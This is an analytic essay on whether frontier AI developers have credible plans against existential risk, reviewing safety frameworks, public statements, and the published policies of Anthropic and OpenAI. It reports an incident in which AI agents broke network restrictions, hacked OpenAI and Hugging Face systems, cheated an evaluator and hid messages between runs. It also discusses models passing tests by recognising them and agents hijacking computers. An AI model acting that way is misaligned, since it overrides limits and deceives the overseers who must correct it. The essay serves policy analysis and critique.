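# Existential Safety Plans at Frontier AI Companies

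## Companies that aim for superintelligence and the risk they acknowledge

An existential-safety plan is an AI developer's account of how it will avoid an existential catastrophe, whether it builds superintelligence or declines to. Such plans matter because several companies say they are building AI that would surpass humans in nearly every field, or expect it within years, while some of their leaders and researchers say such AI could kill everyone. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which means they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models. Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence and China's Alibaba are pursuing the same technology.

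### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. A single system would qualify if it could do most desk jobs, such as tax accounting, programming and translation, as well as trained people do. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including biology, engineering, persuasion and military strategy, as chess programs already do in chess.

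Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might invent a better training method, its developer would use it to train a stronger model, and that model would look for the next improvement. Companies use the term loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible because Amodei is describing the process and the essay is describing its end point.

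Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. For example, a misaligned model asked to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests instead of fixing the program. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes goal alignment (whether the AI tries to do the task it is given) from value alignment (whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar). Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run. Alignment is difficult because more capable systems meet situations ever further from their training, and developers need them to behave well there whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

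Control refers to measures meant to prevent serious harm even if an AI system is misaligned, such as a sealed test environment or a monitor that can halt an AI agent. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would occur if people survived but AI systems permanently made every important decision. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

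An incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates several of these terms. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The agents were misaligned and the control measures failed for weeks, but this was not a full loss of control because OpenAI did stop the agents. An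 international scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned that OpenAI's success in stopping them offers no assurance about more capable systems.

### What the companies say they are building

Some developers say their goal is superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. On 30 July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence "is now in sight" and promised to bring a personal version to everyone. He contrasted this with rivals who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on the proceeds. In September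 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team that November under Mustafa Suleyman, who calls its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays in the service of people.

The other three companies expect superintelligence more than they advertise it. Google DeepMind's stated aim is AGI, but in 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought AI that could do AI research by itself was only a few years away. xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe, though Musk said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. Anthropic presents itself as building powerful AI because somebody will build it anyway. Amodei argues that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian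 governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Earlier in 2026, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

It is not clear how much the difference matters. Pachocki lists an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's current priorities, which also include "a personal AGI" for everyone. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company that automates AI research is working on the most likely route to superintelligence, whatever its stated mission. Anthropic's reluctance to use the word "superintelligence" therefore does not reduce its obligation to have a plan.

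### What they say about the danger

Company leaders publicly acknowledged the risk as early as May 2023, when Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and Suleyman, along with hundreds of academics, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. At the time, support for this concern came mostly from arguments. By 2026 the companies could cite incidents of their own, and their leaders were describing the risk in more specific terms.

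In an essay OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki is concerned that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In an essay from the same month, Amodei treats the OpenAI incident as a warning. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers into one persistent network, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both men call for a slower pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman agreed with Amodei, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but left the details open.

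Other developers have committed themselves to less. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026 that says its models must never resist correction or shutdown, widen their own scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These rules address the risk of losing control of AI. Meta's letter discusses safety briefly. It says that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company must be rigorous about them and careful about what it releases openly, but it does not mention extinction.

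### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote; they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

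According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

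Unlike earlier resignations of this kind, this one drew public agreement from inside the company. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers have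 only methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

One of two sceptical responses was that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. This charge fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to his account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same defence does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for a company that was preparing to list its shares. But admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is unlikely to attract investors.

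The other complaint, made in a Fortune commentary (2026), was that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or specific cases in which leaders had ignored a warning. That is a fair objection to Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, and more than 100 million views do not make up for the missing evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that true and false warnings can spread by the same mechanism, with each repetition making the claim seem more plausible.

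Hubinger's 10% figure is one person's judgement, and such estimates are imprecise. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more probable, which means that either the wording affected the answers or different people answered the two questions. Hubinger's remark about the plan describes the state of work he leads, and thinking the 10% figure is far too high is not a reason to doubt that description.

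### Why timing matters

On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. The absence of a plan is more pressing because the companies' own figures on how much AI research AI systems now do make it hard to assume that superintelligence is far off.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact share.

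Other measures point the same way:

- Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, and people had expected it to stay human for longer than coding.
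- METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.
- The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents went from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, on a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

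None of these measures how much faster research goes. Spending shows use, and an AI system can lead many tasks without removing the slowest step. Anthropic was more restrained about speed itself, judging in its August 2026 risk report that research was significantly faster with AI help but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators got unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

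Forecasts differ widely. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that AI will be able to train its own successor before the end of 2028, according to the summary in *Recursive self-improvement*. AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says there is too little evidence to settle the matter and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

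A developer may therefore have little time between the first clear warning and a system it cannot control. Faster research also makes small errors more dangerous. Anthropic's June essay, as quoted by The Decoder, describes a scenario in which rare cases of misalignment compound as one generation of AI builds the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

In reply, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer largely a hope that more powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Hubinger knows that hope as well as anyone and still wrote that there is no plan. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute grades the companies on safety, had made the same complaint from outside the companies in December 2025. Yet all of these companies employ people who work on safety, and several publish long documents about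 it. This leaves open what a developer would have to write down, beyond research projects and good intentions, before Hubinger's "not yet" stopped being true.

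## What an existential-safety plan is

Hubinger's admission concerned one problem, aligning superintelligence. A complete plan also has to deal with theft, misuse and the abuse of power, and it has to connect research to decisions. It has six parts:

- the outcome the developer wants, which may be a superintelligence that people can still correct, or no superintelligence at all
- the failures it must prevent along the way, such as a model escaping, a foreign state stealing it or executives using it to seize power
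- the steps, in order
- the people and computing power it commits to each step
- the evidence it requires before it takes each step
- what it will do if a step fails or the evidence never arrives

Suppose a developer wants AI agents to run its research without a person approving each experiment, but fears that the agents will sabotage the training of the next model. It assigns forty engineers and a tenth of its computing power to monitoring. Before it gives the agents this freedom, an outside team hides 200 acts of sabotage in their work, and the monitors must catch at least 195. If the monitors catch fewer, the agents go back to supervised work, and the head of safety decides when to repeat the test. Any of these numbers may be wrong, but a critic can point to the wrong one and explain why, which would be impossible if the developer had only promised to monitor its agents carefully.

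*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run AGI development itself, sets similar priorities. Such a project should keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than humans, plan for the world after AGI, and keep the option of turning back, which is essential because adequate safeguards may not exist. *Planning and Preparedness*, which describes work at the US policy institute RAND, asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

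The complaint that nobody has such a plan is older than the current companies' talk of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, includes the entry "There's no plan". Yudkowsky thought that any surviving world would have had a written, public plan decades earlier. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected much of the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) but accepted part of this entry. He wrote that no existing plan for aligning AI had an especially high chance of working without a lot of iteration, but that starting from something that could work on paper would still leave people much better off.

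A plan does not have to be right in every detail from the start, but it should include rules for revising it, because a developer that can drop any requirement once it becomes inconvenient has not committed to anything.

Safety plans can be much more detailed than the ones companies usually offer. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. Separate documents cover verification, covert AI projects, security, the pace of capability growth, alignment and the proposal's assumptions. The plan is for governments, and no company could carry it out alone, but a company could write about its own models in as much detail.

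### What the Future of Life Institute asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies, partly on whether they have published a comprehensive and concrete strategy for managing catastrophic risks from AGI and superintelligence. This indicator has three components.

The technical alignment and control plan is the most demanding. Companies should have detailed research agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon, because several companies expect AGI within two to five years. They should also be able to show that they would detect a misaligned system and reliably prevent it from escaping human control. Finally, they need clear protocols for serious warning signs. Such protocols might have helped OpenAI understand sooner what its agents were doing in the 2026 incident.

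AGI planning covers the period in which AI matches or surpasses humans in critical fields and makes large-scale harm easier. The Institute wants clear criteria for halting development or deployment. It also wants a company to have a roadmap for cyber-defence strong enough to resist terrorist groups and well-resourced states, and to complete that roadmap before building critically dangerous systems. Without that defence, the other safeguards may be worthless, because anyone who steals a copy of a model can remove them.

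A plan for post-AGI governance should describe how the company would govern superintelligence or enable society to control it. Companies also need reliable protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power. They should explain how they would prevent extreme concentration of power and distribute the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

The Institute counts only public documents and excludes those that mainly advise other actors, such as governments. It notes whether a company's leadership has adopted a document as strategy or its researchers have only proposed it. It also looks for a quantitative safety plan, which would put numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control fails. It found none at the nine companies.

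### Whether this asks too much

The demand about unemployment goes too far, because one developer cannot set taxes or run a welfare system, and its rivals' products would destroy jobs even if its own did not. Mass unemployment is also not an existential risk in itself, because a society can recover from it. Concentration of power, by contrast, could cause a permanent loss if a handful of people controlled a superintelligence and nobody could remove them. The developer is well placed to prevent this because it decides who can give the system orders.

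The demand is harder to meet because advice to governments does not count. Koetsier reports in *Surviving SuperIntelligence* that OpenAI has published a white paper proposing a new economic framework to distribute the wealth AI generates. This would probably not count, because it is mostly a proposal for others to carry out. A company therefore has to explain how it would share the benefits, but gets no credit for proposing the laws through which most of the sharing would happen.

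A developer may not be able to leave everything after AGI to ordinary politics. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* distinguishes a future in which society has time to adapt and "conventional tools of public policy should work" from one in which superintelligence arrives in ways and at a speed humanity has never seen, which OpenAI thinks would need more innovative measures. A company that takes the faster future seriously should answer for what it controls: who commands the system, who can dismiss those people, what share of its profits it has bound itself to give away, and what it needs from governments before going further.

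No company can meet the demand for an agenda "highly likely" to solve alignment today. But the Institute asks for it soon only because the companies expect to build AGI soon, and a developer that finds the standard impossible can build AGI later or not at all. The requirement for numerical bounds is more doubtful, because there is no established method for calculating the chance that a superintelligence is misaligned. Any figure a company published now would be mostly a guess.

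### How a safety framework works

Of the documents companies actually publish, the safety framework comes closest to a plan, because it ties evidence to decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve of them and compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A good framework works like this:

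1. The developer names a threat and works out how it would come about. For instance, a model might give an untrained person the help needed to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes too serious to leave unguarded. The threshold should follow from a stated risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept.
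3. It tests each new model against the threshold, with a safety margin in case the tests miss something.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have safeguards of a matching strength, such as filters on dangerous questions and security against theft.
5. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the developer should pause development or deployment until they are.

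OpenAI took GPT-5 through such a process in 2025. Its framework tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ran quick automated tests and slower, deeper ones, some with outsiders, and compiled the results in a report for its internal Safety Advisory Group. The group concluded that GPT-5-Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, had reached the threshold OpenAI calls High, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before release. Its Preparedness team described the safeguards in another report, and outside testers tried to break them.

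This work is worthwhile and can keep a dangerous product off the market. But with GPT-5, the main danger was a person misusing the model. The safeguards had to stop that person, and nobody expected the model itself to work against them. A misaligned superintelligence would work against them, and it would be better than its developers at finding weaknesses in the safeguards.

Superintelligence also changes the evidence a developer can offer for safety. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a model is safe: it lacks the ability to cause the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The first argument applies to a model that stays below a capability threshold, but not to a superintelligence, which has the ability by definition. The second is weaker for a superintelligence because people would have to contain a system that plans better than they do. The developer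 would therefore rely heavily on the third, and capability tests do not measure whether a system would attempt harm.

The frameworks are weakest on this point. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies typically describing open research directions. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, which superintelligence would probably bring. Companies have since revised several frameworks, and Meta has added loss of control as a category of risk. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta lists some of the broadest concerns, including models copying themselves and the erosion of human oversight, without a binding commitment to assess or mitigate them.

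Defenders of this approach reply that developers don't have to leap from today's models to superintelligence. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the alignment techniques used on GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to handle one change at a time, such as the one from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers would keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increased, so their methods would not have to work across one drastic jump. If this is right, a framework that works for each next model might be enough for much of the path to superintelligence.

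A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on its models being too weak to hide it, and that these methods are becoming less reliable as the models improve. The post's author replied that this seemed "very possible". Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company acknowledges that these systems' capacity for deception could compromise that work.

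The objection shows that the gradual approach depends on each test still measuring what it measured before, but it does not refute the approach. Once a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, its pass will look the same as every earlier one. A plan for superintelligence needs a way to detect when this has happened, and having one more model pass the framework does not provide one.

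### Other documents that resemble a plan

A research agenda lists the problems that researchers will study and the methods they will try. Google DeepMind's safety team published a long one in April 2025 on preventing misuse and misalignment. This research may produce the methods a plan needs. If it fails, the usual response under an agenda is more research, whereas a plan requires the developer to decide whether it may still build the next system.

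A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A developer might require itself to produce one before taking a step such as releasing a model. Its scope is narrow by design, so a case that a model is safe in a sealed test environment does not cover releasing it to the public, let alone building its successor.

A specification of model behaviour describes how a developer wants its models to act. For example, Microsoft's draft code of conduct includes a rule that models must never resist shutdown. The difficulty is getting a model to follow the rule and finding out whether it does. Meta has promised to publish evaluations of how closely its models follow its own specification. This is better than a specification alone, although a model that recognises the evaluations could undermine them by behaving differently during testing.

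Statements of principles are the furthest from a plan. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* endorses defence in depth (several layers of safeguards), safety methods that improve as models do, and human control. A developer could honour all of these sensible commitments and still not know how many layers it needs or what to do when they fail. OpenAI's *Our principles* is closer to a plan. In it, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". To turn that expectation into a rule for when to stop, OpenAI would have to specify which problems must be solved, what counts as sufficient, and who decides.

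The same is true of principles about power. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* commits the company to resisting AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". A plan would apply that commitment to OpenAI's own executives and name the person or body able to overrule them.

### Four meanings of "without a plan"

People who say that a company is building superintelligence without a plan may mean any of four things.

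Critics who say a company has no existential-safety plan may mean it has no written plan, so even its own staff could not look up what happens next. They may mean it has no published plan, which is all that outsiders can establish by searching. The Future of Life Institute accordingly reports "no explicit strategy found" for how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will each ensure control or alignment of AGI. Critics may also mean the company has no credible plan, because the evidence gives no good reason to expect the plan to succeed or the company to follow it. Or they may mean it has no plan that would work, however convincing the plan looks.

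A secret plan might work, a published one might be hopeless, and a credible one might fail because the evidence for it was misleading. In 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had no explicit strategy yet but was developing one, according to the Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). By the 2026 edition, Z.ai reported having an internal strategy that it had not made public. If both answers were accurate, the company now has a plan, but outsiders are hardly better placed to judge it.

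Hubinger's remark is best read as a comment on credibility. Given his job, he would presumably know of any confidential plan, and he was not denying that Anthropic has written a great deal about safety. Yudkowsky's complaint was broader, since he wanted a written, public plan with no "giant visible gaping holes".

What matters most about a plan is whether it would work, but nobody can observe this in advance or correct the plan after an existential catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to proceed therefore has to rely on how credible the plan is. Publishing the plan matters largely because it lets other people find flaws before the developer acts on it.

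### Five invented developers

A developer could have 300 safety researchers, a distinguished publication record and a published agenda, and still lack a credible plan because there is no condition under which it would stop. Its researchers might solve alignment in time, but its systems would then be safe partly by luck, because nothing made the rest of the company wait for the researchers. If they instead discovered that the problem was much harder than anyone thought, the developer's rules would not require it to change what it builds next.

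A developer might have a detailed plan but keep it confidential, for some good reasons. Publishing exactly how its monitors work could help hackers, and could help a future model trained on the published text evade the monitors. But outsiders cannot distinguish this developer from one that only pretends to have a plan. It could publish the outcome it seeks, the order of its steps and its conditions for stopping, and show the sensitive details to outside assessors. Until it does something like that, the public has no reason to rely on its plan, even if the plan exists and would work.

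A developer might instead promise to do whatever regulators order, but the orders may never come. Obeying the law is a good policy, and a regulator with expert staff and the power to halt training could supply much of what a plan needs. However, the Future of Life Institute lists no binding Chinese rules under existential safety, only speeches and guidance, such as a government framework calling for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival. A developer in China could therefore obey every binding rule and still have no instructions on how to prevent loss of control. A reviewer for the Institute called such complete deference "complete passivity". The criticism is fair, because a developer usually learns of a new danger in its own models before any regulator does.

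A developer that will not build superintelligence without proof of safety can decline to build, so it does not have to know how to solve alignment, but it must say what would count as proof. A mathematical proof that a system will behave well in the open world is probably unattainable, so a developer that insists on one has in effect decided never to build. A developer that would accept something weaker needs to specify what. Either developer also needs to stop well short of superintelligence, since AI systems that do its research might reach superintelligence before anyone had approved it.

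OpenAI has moved towards this position. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They left the most contentious decisions open: where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

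Finally, a developer may have a sound, public plan but nobody to carry it out. An expert who read only the document might approve it, but the plan would fail the first time it called for a test that no one had the time or skill to run. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, describes a possible example. It relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which was responsible for assessing whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. OpenAI could have given the testing to other teams, so the report does not show that it stopped. It does show why a plan should name the people responsible for each step and the computing power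 they can use, and why outsiders need to know when either changes.

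## What each company has published

None of the frontier developers has put all six parts of a plan into one document. Readers have to piece each company's plan together from policies, essays, research papers and blog posts, some of which bind the company more than others. Staff can hold executives to a policy that the board has approved, but a researcher's essay doesn't commit executives to anything, even if it describes the company's work accurately.

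### Anthropic

Anthropic has said since 2023 that it does not know how hard alignment will be. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions but was not confident that it would go well. The paper describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough, and most of the remaining danger comes from misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job is to collect evidence of that and persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI.

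In this essay, Anthropic's task changes with the evidence. The company also wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence against it. But it did not specify which findings would show whether that scenario is true, so no particular result obliges it to issue a warning. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, argues that Anthropic's writings committed it to this caution, and that people should now treat it more like an ordinary frontier lab than a mission-first safety organisation.

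Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a more practical approach in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He compares a developer of early AGI to a child who can't bowl straight and relies on bumpers to keep the ball out of the gutter. The developer may not know how to train an aligned model reliably, but it can set up several independent ways to detect misalignment, such as reading the model's reasoning, staging situations that tempt it to misbehave and examining its internal workings. If any of these finds signs of misalignment, the developer returns to an earlier point in training, changes something and tries again.

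This proposal is a sensible way to handle a problem nobody knows how to solve at the first attempt. Its main risk is that a developer who retrains a model until the alarms stop may end up with one that is good at not triggering them. One researcher wrote it for early AGI, and it is not company policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a safety framework, sets out the company's official position. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint board members.

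Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept two lists in this policy. One contains what it plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it does not promise to follow on its own. Both lists cover four thresholds:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
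- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones
- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors
- AI that automates research, above all AI research

Anthropic would consider the last threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. It promises to then complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would also assess Claude's alignment systematically, become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and publish the results with at least one external review.

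Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a major state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should make the same argument about its own employees, which Anthropic thinks would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not get around. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves.

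The first list is mostly tasks and the second mostly results. Anthropic could finish every task on its own list and still be unable to show that its models were safe, and this would not count as a failure under the policy. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but acknowledges that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. The researchers add that whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. They are right about honesty, since a promise that everyone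 expects the company to break protects nobody. But the change also turns the part of the policy that comes closest to describing safe superintelligence into advice.

The steps are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower them merely because it cannot reach them. By April 2026 it had met two, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had launched the security projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both achievements are modest, since they involved only starting projects and writing a report. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

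Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and the riskiest models that only its staff use, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. If Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, it has to explain why in the report. At least 200 employees receive the complete version, which makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead the public without someone inside noticing. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

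Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The public may therefore learn of the danger after the model has spent weeks doing research inside the company, which is late if the danger comes from AI systems that improve their successors.

Anthropic's documents are most useful on which failures to prevent and what evidence to collect, and weakest on what happens after AI can do all of Anthropic's research. The policy sets no threshold above that level, although a system that reached it might quickly produce something far more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

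### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders have published what they call a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Their three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy while sharing the gains, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. They think a future in which AI automates everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they want people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

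This clearly states the outcome OpenAI wants. OpenAI makes the same choice in its principles, where it contrasts a future where a handful of companies control superintelligence with one where people hold that power in a decentralised way. Altman and Pachocki also give the first large step and a rough date for it. But they do not say what evidence OpenAI would need before letting the automated researcher work on its own successor, or what OpenAI would do if the researcher proved untrustworthy. They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", but do not say who would decide when it is needed.

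Three months later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warned that a very capable agent instructed to do harm is likely to go beyond what its operator intended, perhaps into something much worse. Spreading AI widely adds to this danger, because many more people could give such instructions if everyone had a personal AGI. OpenAI's answer is to use AI for defence. Pachocki wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, and considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. The argument works only if the defensive systems are themselves aligned.

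OpenAI set out its general approach in the undated *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI sorts failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption to society. It once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, which is partly why it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each one, watches what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next. If a future model is too dangerous to release even given its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model has developed.

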